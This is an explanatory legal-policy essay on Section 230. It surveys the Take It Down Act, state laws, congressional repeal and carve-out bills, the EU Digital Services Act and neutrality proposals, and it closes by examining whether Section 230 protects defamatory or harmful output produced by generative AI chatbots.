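Like the Take It Down Act, California's AB 2655 required platforms to remove content after a complaint. The crucial difference for Section 230 is that the Take It Down Act is a federal law. Congress didn't amend Section 230 when it passed the act, and a platform could point out that Section 230 has no general exception for federal civil law. But courts usually let a later, more specific statute prevail over an earlier, general one, and the platform's reading would leave the act's removal duty with almost no effect.

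The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful images too. Platforms have an incentive to do so. If a post earns 2 cents, as on the invented site in the previous section, no company will risk a penalty of more than $50,000 to keep it. The Take It Down Act also protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. It lacks two safeguards found in copyright law, which lets users send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false complaints. Moderators also can't tell from a nude image whether the person in it consented, so the easiest policy is to grant every request.

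Supporters have a good answer for the images the law is meant to cover, because an intimate image can spread widely in two days and taking it down later may not help much. Wrongly removing a consensual photograph also usually does less damage than leaving up a nonconsensual one. This answer is weaker if people use the process against other material, such as a news photograph they dislike. Congress could have reduced that risk by penalizing false requests, without giving platforms more time.

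### Bills in Congress

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of AI-generated intimate images a right to sue, including against people who make or possess deepfake pornography and intend to disclose it. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by November 17, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Section 230 wouldn't protect the person who made an image, but it would probably still defeat a victim's lawsuit against a website that hosted it.

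The two chambers have also produced rival bills on children's safety. The House passed the KIDS Act in June (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The package combines a revised Kids Online Safety Act with several other internet bills. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney objects that it seeks to control people's web browsing and private messages (*The House Passed The KIDS Act*, 2026). On August 5 a Senate committee approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Campbell, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*, 2026).

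The main dispute is over a "duty of care," according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Only the Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A week before the revised House version passed, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the Senate bill, called it "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

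A duty of care that a platform can satisfy by turning off autoplay regulates design. A duty to keep dieting videos away from girls at risk of eating disorders requires the platform to sort lawful speech by subject. Congress can override Section 230 to impose either duty, but the First Amendment objection to the second is much stronger.

Any of the three bills that hasn't passed both chambers will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. In November some senators still hoped to pass online-safety measures as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version includes a proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

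Hawley and Durbin have also introduced a bill that would expose companies to more lawsuits without changing Section 230. Many services require users to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. The bill would make those agreements unenforceable when a minor suffers harm online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate hearing that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name ..." Mollenkamp reported.

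### What states could do without Section 230

If Congress repealed Section 230, including (e)(3), most of the state laws in this section would face the same legal challenges as before. Courts would still judge laws on feeds, age checks and nudification mainly under the First Amendment. AB 2655 would return to Judge Mendez, who would probably find much of it unconstitutional.

Without Section 230, regulation would change most for unlawful content. States could make platforms liable for libels and scams that they knew about, and could apply more of their criminal law to services that knowingly host illegal material. The First Amendment would probably still protect services that didn't know about the material, as it protects bookshops that don't know what is in the books they sell.

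Another California law, SB 1144, imposed new duties on online marketplaces to reduce the sale of stolen goods, which raises fewer free-speech problems than political parody does. In July 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that Section 230 probably preempted the law, according to the Daily Journal. She didn't reach NetChoice's First Amendment claim. She also found that the INFORM Act, a 2022 federal law on marketplace sellers, probably preempted part of SB 1144, so repealing Section 230 wouldn't have been enough to save all of it.

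The number of court decisions probably understates the effect of Section 230, because legislators may not pass laws that their lawyers expect it to block, and no one can count those laws. The subjects that states have chosen to regulate suggest that its effect beyond that of the First Amendment is narrow but important. It adds little protection for lawful speech that a state wants to suppress, but a great deal for companies that knowingly carry fraud or defamation.

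A state that wants to reduce scam advertising can sometimes avoid Section 230's limits by regulating something other than the advertisements. It could require Meta to verify each advertiser's identity before accepting payment. Meta could do that without reading any ads, just as Airbnb could check a property's registration without reading the host's description. The law would catch fewer scams than a fine for each fraudulent ad, because a scammer can have valid identification, but courts would be much more likely to uphold it.

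## Proposals to repeal or amend the law

Congress, unlike the states, can change Section 230 itself. Its members have proposed repealing the statute, adding exceptions to it, and making its protection depend on how a company behaves. None of the bills described below had become law by early December 2026.

### The sunset bills

In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) with eight colleagues, making five sponsors from each party. Unless Congress acts first, the bill would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law, without replacing it.

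Most of the bill's text updates other federal laws that refer to Section 230, but some of these edits would have practical effects. One deletes the rule that stops US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service if Section 230 would have barred the claim in the US. Another changes federal drug law, which exempts companies that merely host other people's messages from some offenses involving online sales, provided they don't select or alter the messages. Under current law, deleting a message in line with Section 230 doesn't count as selecting. The bill removes that provision, so a host that deletes some drug advertisements could arguably lose its exemption for the ones it misses, a smaller version of the problem Prodigy faced.

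Two other proposals would end the statute. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill that would make Section 230 expire after December 31, 2026. By April it had no cosponsors, according to *H.R. 6746*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a repeal in her plan for national AI legislation. Her office's December 2025 outline promised only to reform Section 230, but the draft she released in March 2026 "sunsets" it, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the nearly 300-page draft uses Graham's two-year deadline and that Blackburn had not yet formally introduced it.

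The Graham-Durbin bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposes repeal. He told a hearing in March that platforms would "engage in more censorship, to protect themselves from litigation," as quoted in Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). The committee had not taken up the bill by then, and PolicySoup's *Sunset Section 230 Act* still lists it as in committee.

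Sponsors of the bill to sunset Section 230 make two different arguments for it in a press release from Durbin's office, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota wants people to be able to sue platforms as they could sue over nearly any other product. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut treats the deadline as a threat, telling companies to "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever."

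The threat makes some sense because companies that like the current law have no reason to help change it. But it works only if senators can agree on a replacement within two years. If they can't, the law is fully repealed, even though some senators wanted repeal only as leverage. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School, a former Google lawyer, doubts that the threat would frighten the right companies. In her testimony to the March hearing, *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), she argued that when the largest platforms agree to "come to the table," they are signaling that they can live with the consequences.

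### What courts would apply after a repeal

After a repeal, judges would go back to the First Amendment and the common law, the rules that state courts have built up case by case. In the earlier example, a user of a neighborhood app falsely accuses a dentist of reusing needles. The company would probably have distributor liability, like a bookshop, so her complaint to the company, which makes no difference under *Zeran*, would become central to her case. She could also cite decisions that hold property owners responsible for a libel they knowingly leave up, like the one about the insult on the bar's bathroom wall.

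The Constitution would still limit the dentist's claim. As a private person, she would have to show at least that the company was careless about whether the post was true. A politician would have to show that the company knew the post was false or seriously doubted it. A complaint alone often won't prove that, because people accused of wrongdoing tend to deny it whether or not they did it. Ignoring complaints would therefore be legally riskier for posts about private people than for political criticism, but a moderator with 20 seconds per post may not distinguish between the two.

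Keller expects a repeal to also bring back something close to *Stratton Oakmont*, under which a service that screened some posts was liable for all of them. She told the senators that most platforms would have two safe courses, to moderate until only bland material remained or not to moderate at all. New York's courts have since moved away from the *Stratton Oakmont* rule, though. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), the state's highest court held under the common law, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of an impostor's messages. It added that removing vulgar language from some messages would not make Prodigy responsible for millions of others. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Lunney*, but after 30 years of living with the internet, judges seem unlikely to prefer *Stratton Oakmont*.

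The more realistic danger is that moderators would give a company knowledge of particular posts. Keller cites the video site Vimeo, which employed people to remove obscenity and hate speech. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so Vimeo spent more than a decade in litigation over whether those moderators had also seen pirated material and failed to remove it. Vimeo has won so far.

YouTube won its copyright case and survived more than $100 million in legal fees. Veoh, another video site, won on nearly the same grounds but went bankrupt in the process. Keller puts an early-stage startup's average total spending at $55,000 a month. By Engine's estimates, a lawsuit that goes through discovery would cost such a company two to nine months of its budget.

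Many plaintiffs would still lose if Section 230 were repealed. Keller cites a study of cases in which platforms had raised the statute as a defense. Courts relied mainly on it in only 42 percent of them, and in 28 percent they found the claims invalid without needing it. The statute already deters most weak claims, so these figures can't show how many new lawsuits a repeal would attract. Every state also has its own law of negligence, privacy and product liability, and lower courts could disagree for years about how each applies to a social media feed. The Graham-Durbin bill doesn't settle whether a company could be liable for posts that went up before the repeal.

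### An exception for child sexual exploitation

A narrower approach is to add an exception for one kind of harm, as Congress did for sex trafficking with FOSTA. Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act to help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously.

*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, explains the version that Hawley released in June. Victims could sue a company that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly aided the exploitation or hosted the material. Recklessness usually means being aware of a substantial risk and ignoring it, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew about a specific image. They could recover their actual losses or a fixed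 $300,000, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages. There would be no deadline for suing, and companies could not use Section 230 to limit these lawsuits.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) points out in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that federal law already makes it a serious crime to knowingly possess or distribute this material. But prosecutions don't compensate victims, and prosecutors can't pursue every case. The bill also has an advantage over other carve-outs because sexual images of real children have no lawful version that the public would lose, whereas a defamation rule can lead a platform to delete true reviews.

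The strongest objection concerns end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to read a message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that a court could call a messaging service reckless for carrying images it had no way to see, and that services would weaken their encryption in response. The June text partly addresses this. A court could not hold a company liable solely because it uses encryption, and a company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting the material could defend itself by showing that it could not remove the material without compromising encryption.

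That leaves two problems. The company has to prove the defense at trial, after paying for most of the lawsuit. And because of the word "solely", a victim can still cite encryption alongside other facts, such as a service's failure to act on reports from people who received the images. Holding a company responsible for ignoring such reports seems reasonable, since it could act on them without reading anyone else's messages. Congress could write that responsibility into the law directly, which would give services less reason to fear liability for offering encryption.

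Hawley and Durbin got the bill into a manager's amendment (a package of changes offered by the committee in charge) to the Senate's annual defense bill. In October, more than 100 anti-exploitation and anti-trafficking groups asked congressional leaders to keep it there. The version the House had passed earlier did not include the victims' right to sue, and negotiators for the two chambers had not published a compromise by December 5. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, has nine divisions, including some on water projects and forests. None is devoted to online safety, though the last, "Other Matters," could contain such a provision. Congress has not yet enacted a final text.

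### Exceptions for algorithms and advertising

Other bills would remove protection for particular platform activities, regardless of what the posts are about. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced one such bill in November 2025. The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) would add a subsection to Section 230 requiring for-profit social media platforms to take reasonable care in designing, training and running their recommendation algorithms, to prevent bodily injury or death that a reasonable person would foresee and attribute to the algorithm.

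A platform that broke this duty would lose its (c)(1) protection for the resulting claims, and injured people or their families could sue in federal court. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) from Kelly's office lists exceptions for searches that users make themselves and for neutral ranking methods, which presumably include showing the newest posts first. A Utah Republican and a Maryland Democrat filed an identical bill in the House, Copper Courier reported. PolicyRisk's *Algorithm Accountability Act* lists the Senate version as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

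The bill would largely settle the dispute between federal appeals courts for cases involving bodily injury. Nylah Anderson's mother could sue TikTok in San Francisco as well as in Philadelphia, and she would not need to argue that the feed was TikTok's own speech. But K.G.M.'s depression and anxiety probably aren't bodily injuries, so the bill would do little for many of the plaintiffs now suing over addictive apps.

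Keller argues that the First Amendment bars lawmakers from making platforms promote or demote lawful speech. A "Blackout Challenge" video may well be lawful, and a platform can't take care with it without considering what it shows. Curtis and Kelly's best reply is that their bill limits the duty to physical injury and lets companies host the video and show it to people who search for it. These limits make the bill easier to defend than a general duty to prevent psychological harm, though *Moody* gives platforms a serious argument against it.

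The bill also has the practical drawback that a plaintiff with a plausible story about an injury would get discovery in most cases, even if the company had done everything right. This is true of any test of reasonable care.

A carve-out for paid content avoids some of these difficulties. In 2021 three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Mazie Hirono and Klobuchar, introduced the SAFE TECH Act, which would have ended protection for speech that a company was paid to make available. Under such a rule the buyers in *Calise* could have sued Meta for negligence over fraudulent advertisements. Meta already screens advertisers and charges suspicious ones more, so it can check them and include the risk in its prices. It would also be discouraged from rejecting too many honest advertisers because it would lose their fees, as in Hua and Spier's model.

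The 2021 wording covered much more than advertising, because web hosts and newsletter services also take money to make their customers' words available. Congress could fix that by limiting the exception to advertisements. Small advertisers would then probably pay more, to cover the cost of checking them. Even so, this is one of the easier exceptions to justify, given how much Meta projected it would earn from scams.

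### Protection that depends on a duty of care

Instead of listing exceptions, Congress could require a company to earn its protection. Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) in December 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would amend (c)(1) itself. A service would need a "reasonable process" for preventing cyberstalking and abusive sexual images as far as practicable, and would have to follow the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal procedure, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6334*. (It would also exclude AI-generated content from the protection, which is a separate question.)

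Maloy told KSL, a Utah news outlet, that companies would keep their immunities, but "predicated on their duty to act." This condition is an attractive answer to the complaint that Section 230 protects careless companies as fully as careful ones, and it would reward the screening that Cox and Wyden wanted to encourage.

As with the algorithm bill, the word "reasonable" is likely to lead to long arguments. The bill tries to limit these by having federal regulators write rules within 180 days. If the rules were specific enough, a company could show at the start of a case that it had followed them. But they would have to suit everything from Facebook to a hobbyist's forum, and a company might do only what they list.

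Protection could also depend on conditions unrelated to harmful posts. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, testified against repeal in March but suggested making protection conditional on privacy and transparency standards, according to Tech Policy Press. Such conditions raise fewer First Amendment problems because they don't require a company to judge what its users write, but they also do less for people harmed by a post.

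### Notice, and the European comparison

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. A complaint gives the host knowledge only if a diligent company could tell from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post.

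The European law includes safeguards against wrongful removals that a bare notice rule would lack. A platform must tell users why it removed their posts, let them appeal, and suspend people who keep sending obviously baseless complaints. The smallest companies are exempt from many of these duties. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as harm to minors, and regulators can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

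Under the European arrangement, a platform that fails to explain a removal may have to pay a fine, but it keeps its protection for what users post. The Deepfake Liability Act uses the loss of that protection as the penalty. The European arrangement seems better in this respect, because a regulator can match a fine to the failure, whereas the cost of losing protection depends on who happens to sue.

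Keller, like Judge Wilkinson in *Zeran*, expects platforms under a notice system to give in to nearly every complaint. She cites Europe's separate "right to be forgotten," which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. People have asked Google to remove 7.8 million web pages, and Google reports that nearly half of the requests were legally invalid. This is good evidence that people send a lot of bad complaints, but weaker evidence that companies obey them. Google evidently examined these requests and reached its own conclusion, though a smaller company might not.

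Economists have found that Europe's rules discourage monitoring, a problem the Digital Services Act only partly addresses. A platform doesn't lose protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, but what it finds can still give it knowledge of that content, which can end its protection. Congress would also have trouble copying the Act's duties on wider risks, because some of those risks involve lawful speech, and the First Amendment would prevent a US regulator from punishing a platform for carrying it.

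A more cautious form of notice requires a court order. The PACT Act, first introduced in 2020 by Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, would have removed a platform's protection for content that a court had found unlawful if the platform didn't take it down. Moderators would not have to decide whether an accusation is true, such as a claim that a dentist reuses needles. But getting a court order is slow, and a victim who can't identify the poster may struggle to get one.

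### Conditions on political neutrality

On May 28, 2020, President Trump signed an executive order on "online censorship," two days after Twitter put fact-checking labels on two of his posts about mail-in ballots. Under the order's reading of Section 230, a company that removes posts in bad faith loses the protection of subsection (c)(2) and should face liability like any other publisher. A president can't amend a statute, so Trump had the Commerce Department ask the Federal Communications Commission for rules adopting this reading. The commission issued none before he left office, and President Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

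The Justice Department sent Congress a draft law in September 2020. It would have made three changes to the rules on removing posts:

- Companies could no longer rely on (c)(1) when they took something down, only on (c)(2).
- A narrower list, including unlawful material and the promotion of terrorism, would replace the phrase "otherwise objectionable."
- Good faith would require a company to follow its published terms, avoid pretexts and generally tell the user why it had acted.

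The same draft would have made companies more liable for some posts they left up, including posts a court had already found defamatory. Congress didn't adopt it. That December, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

Supporters of neutrality rules reasonably argue that a few companies control much of public discussion, and that Congress could ask for something in return for a legal benefit that newspapers don't get. The main objection is that such rules may violate the First Amendment. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state may force a private company to carry a better balance of views. A condition on Section 230 is less direct than a command, but courts are often suspicious when the government withholds a benefit to punish protected speech. Judges would also have to decide whether a removal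 was political, which is not obvious when the post is about vaccines or crime.

Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a narrower bill in 2025 to deny protection to platforms that censor political speech as a result of communications with the government. The bill is easier to defend because the First Amendment forbids officials to coerce a company into silencing people. But it is hard to prove that the government caused a removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case about pressure from the Biden administration largely because the plaintiffs couldn't trace particular removals to that pressure. Platforms had already been removing similar posts under their own rules.

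Schmitt's bill would also punish companies that give in to pressure from officials, but not the officials themselves. Keller argues that Section 230 helps platforms resist such pressure, and points out that YouTube carried an interview with a Senate candidate that the broadcaster CBS had declined to air. Broadcasters need federal licenses and YouTube doesn't, so Section 230 may not explain much of that difference. Still, exposing companies to more lawsuits seems unlikely to help them resist pressure.

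Cruz proposed a milder bill in June 2025 that would make platforms publish their rules, warn users in writing before suspending them, and report on enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar requirements.

### Why the parties want opposite results

In the press release for the Graham-Durbin bill, Blackburn says that technology companies use Section 230 to "censor conservative voices." Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, hopes in the same release that repeal will protect people from "harm, misinformation, and exploitation." Blackburn wants platforms to remove fewer political posts, while Welch apparently wants them to do more about false ones. Both can support the bill because it would repeal a law they dislike without specifying what would replace it.

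Repealing Section 230 can't give both Blackburn and Welch what they want. Companies would face new lawsuits over unlawful posts they left up, but far fewer over posts they took down, because users have no First Amendment claim against a private company and most have agreed to terms that let it delete their posts. Companies would therefore probably remove more posts, as Cruz warned. That should worry Blackburn, unless many companies stopped moderating to avoid learning about unlawful posts. Welch would be disappointed too, because most misinformation is lawful and repeal would give nobody a new right to sue over it.

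The division isn't strictly partisan. Like Durbin, Graham and Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, justified the bill by citing harm to victims and children. At the March hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, shared the Republicans' concern about officials who pressure media companies, though her examples included pressure from the Trump administration. Both parties want platforms to remove more content that exploits children, which helps explain why the Hawley-Durbin bill has advanced further than the proposals on political speech.

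### One defamatory post under each proposal

Suppose again that the dentist reports an ordinary user's false post about needles and the company leaves it up for two months, this time without promising to delete it. The dentist sues the company for defamation.

| Proposal | Could she sue the company? |
|---|---|
| Current law | No. Under *Zeran* her complaint makes no difference. |
| Graham-Durbin sunset | Yes, after two years. She would have to show that the company knew or had reason to know that the post was defamatory, and meet the First Amendment's requirements. |
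| STOP CSAM Act | No. It covers only child sexual exploitation. |
| Algorithm Accountability Act | No, even if the app recommended the post, because she lost business and suffered no bodily injury. |
| Exception for paid advertising | No, unless the post was a paid advertisement. |
| Deepfake Liability Act | Probably not, if the company has the required process for stalking and sexual images. If it doesn't, its protection might fail for her claim too. |
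| European-style notice rule | Possibly. Her complaint would have to make the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, which is difficult when the dispute is about what happened in her office. |
| PACT Act | Not at first. She could if a court found the post unlawful and the company still didn't remove it. |
| Justice Department's 2020 draft | Not at first. She would need a final judgment that the post was defamatory, and the company would have to ignore it. |
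| Schmitt's condition on government pressure | No. Her complaint is about a post that stayed up, and no official was involved. |

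## Whether the text of the law covers AI-generated output

The Deepfake Liability Act would also remove Section 230 protection from AI-generated content. That would change little if Section 230 doesn't already protect such content. The law doesn't mention generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Congress wrote it long before people had such software.

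A company that runs a chatbot would probably meet the first part of the three-part test. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, expects many generative AI systems to qualify as interactive computer services. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, agree about online systems but think a model that runs entirely on a user's own device might not qualify. The second part is also easy to meet when the plaintiff is suing over what a chatbot's reply says. People disagree about the third part, which requires someone else to have supplied the content.

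### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a local dentist is any good, and it replies that state regulators fined the dentist for reusing needles. The claim is false, and no person has ever written it.

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that predict which word is likely to come next. Ryan borrows an example from Google: after "peanut butter and," the word "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace." A reply to the woman's question depends on these steps:

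| Step | What happens | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering text | The company collects a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. | Other people wrote most of it. The company selected it. |
| Training | Software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts that text well. | The company |
| Tuning | People write sample answers or rate the model's answers, and the company adjusts the weights again. | The company and its contractors, and sometimes users |
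| Prompting | The user types a request, and the company usually adds instructions of its own. | The user and the company |
| Retrieval (in some products) | Software looks up web pages or documents and adds them to the prompt. | Other people wrote the pages. The company's software picked them. |
| Choosing words | The model gives each possible next word a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats. | The company's model, with some chance involved |

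Other people contribute at some steps, but the company contributes at every one, and a company responsible even "in part" for content has no protection for it. But under the material-contribution test, a court would look for the source of what makes the reply unlawful, which here is the false claim about the fine. Neither the training text nor the woman's question contained that claim. It first appeared in the last step, when the software strung together words that often occur near each other in writing about dentists and regulators.

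Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. For example, an early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the 2023 article, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, which may explain the association. Henderson and colleagues add that models are more accurate about people who appear often in the training text, such as Richard Nixon, than about lesser-known people.

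### The argument that the company is the author

The basic textual argument is that AI output isn't the content of "another" because the AI company selects the training data, tunes the model and sets the parameters it runs with. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument to a Senate committee in March (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). Matt Perault, a technology-policy scholar, predicted in Lawfare in 2023 that courts would probably treat language models as information content providers.

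Section 230's two authors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, have both said that it doesn't protect content generated by AI chatbots. Cox said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense," as quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). When an interviewer asked him about a chatbot reply that falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article, Cox said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that," according to Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023). In January 2026, after users had prompted the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children, Wyden said that "AI chatbots are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon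 Musk's Ass*.

Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, and Wyden and Cox could not have had chatbots in mind when they wrote Section 230 in 1995. They themselves compared the arrival of AI to standing on the shore of an uncharted ocean (Wyden and Cox, 2023). Their opinion is persuasive mainly because it fits the statute's wording, especially "in part."

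Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark at the *Gonzalez v. Google* argument in February 2023 deserves even more caution. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," and that this "is not protected." Nover, in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, takes this to suggest that the statute doesn't cover chatbots. But the longer passage that Henderson and colleagues reproduce shows Gorsuch restating a lawyer's argument as the premise of a question. He then said "let's assume that's right" and turned to YouTube's recommendations. He may well hold that view himself.

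The law professor Eugene Volokh has worked out the argument in most detail, in his article *Large Libel Models?* and in a post based on it, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He compares two bloggers. Section 230 protects the one who reposts a stranger's libel, but not the one who copies single words from many different web pages and arranges them into a new libel. Volokh thinks a chatbot's invented accusation is like the second blogger's post.

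He also argues from the purpose of the law. In an ordinary Section 230 case the victim can, at least in theory, sue the person who wrote the post. If the statute protected an AI company for an accusation that its model invented, the victim would have nobody to sue. (A user who knowingly spread the accusation could be liable, as Volokh acknowledges in First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, but the woman who asked about the dentist may have told no one.)

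Reason raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the other "information content provider," which would mean a company asking a court to treat its own software as a third party. But the definition covers only a "person or entity," and Henderson and colleagues note that AI systems are neither.

### The user's prompt and other people's words

The best-known argument for protection came from Jess Miers, a lawyer then at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), she wrote that ChatGPT "does not invent, create, or develop outputs absent any prompting" from a user, and compared it to the protected comment box on Roommates.com. In a reply to a reader, she called the prompt the strongest argument for protection.

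The argument works when the user supplies the unlawful part. If someone tells a chatbot to write a story in which the dentist reuses needles, the accusation comes from the user. But the woman typed a question and got back an accusation, whereas a comment box shows only what the user typed. Miers also wrote that she didn't know what would follow once AI acted without human prompting. An AI agent that works for hours on a one-line instruction comes close to that situation.

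AI companies have tried to assign responsibility to users by contract. According to *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), their terms of service make users solely responsible for harmful outputs, even though the company alone determines the underlying model. Such a term may matter between the company and the user, but it can't bind the dentist, who never agreed to it, and it doesn't change who produced the sentence about her.

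Miers's other main argument was that ChatGPT's material comes from third parties, because OpenAI trained the model on text from the web. Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania makes a similar point and concludes that the platform can't be a speaker, according to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*. Some precedent supports them, since courts have protected the excerpts that search engines display automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that two federal trial courts protected autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search as a user types. Those courts reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected the plaintiff's name with the suggested words.

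That reasoning doesn't easily apply to the dentist, because nobody had connected her with a fine. Miers conceded that the argument from remixed content "isn't the strongest." In *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer's article in the Daily Journal, Baughman (2026) says the argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. Proving this could be hard without access to the company's training data. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge would ordinarily accept a plausible allegation that the falsehood was new, and the plaintiff could then seek proof in discovery.

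A related argument is that a language model is a neutral tool because the same process produces lawful and unlawful replies, much as Facebook's software in *Force* matched all kinds of posts with users. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, quotes Collin Walke, a lawyer who thinks companies could rely on rulings about "content neutral" algorithms, although he reads the law's text as denying them protection. However, those algorithms arranged posts that users had already written. If the company's model created the content, the neutrality of the process doesn't make someone else its author.

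### "Pick, choose, analyze, or digest"

Subsection (f)(4) offers a better textual argument for protection. An interactive computer service can be an "access software provider," which the U.S. Code defines as a provider of software or tools that do at least one of several things to content, such as filter it, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, or search, organize or translate it.

Congress seems to have expected that a protected service might do more than display posts unchanged, because the statute lists digesting and translating content among the things such a service does. Digesting a text can mean condensing it, which usually requires some new wording, and a translation is almost entirely new wording. If new wording alone made a company the author, the company would lose protection for doing things that the statute lists.

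One reply is that (f)(4) describes who can claim the protection, not which content it covers. Roommates.com was an interactive computer service but had no immunity for its own menus. Another reply is that every verb on the list describes something done to existing content, and the list doesn't include "create" or "write." Gorsuch used the same verbs when he said that writing a poem goes beyond them.

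The second reply answers the argument well for content the model invents, but not for a faithful summary or translation. Subsection (f)(4) probably doesn't settle even those cases, since a court still has to decide who supplied the unlawful part, but it makes it hard to argue that every sentence a model produces is the company's own content.

By 2026, Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind about chatbots. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, and that this makes the companies at least partial creators of the output, which Section 230 does not protect. In Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026), she said that training a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions." Her new view resembles the reasoning in *Anderson*. AI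 companies that call their chatbots' replies protected expression would face the same tension as social media platforms after *Moody*.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, also accepts that a language model can contribute materially to unlawful speech, but describes the cases where this may be true as narrow. They are probably a small share of everything chatbots produce, but that is little help to a company sued over an accusation its chatbot invented, which is the clearest of those cases.

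### Why the design of the system matters

Henderson and colleagues argue that whether the law covers AI output depends on the system. They describe a spectrum from a search engine, which retrieves what others wrote, to a "creative engine," which produces new text.

A company has the strongest claim to protection if its system answers only with exact quotations, but even then the choice of quotation can create the harm. The article describes a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered by quoting the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This." Every word came from the website, but the system presented a warning as a recommendation.

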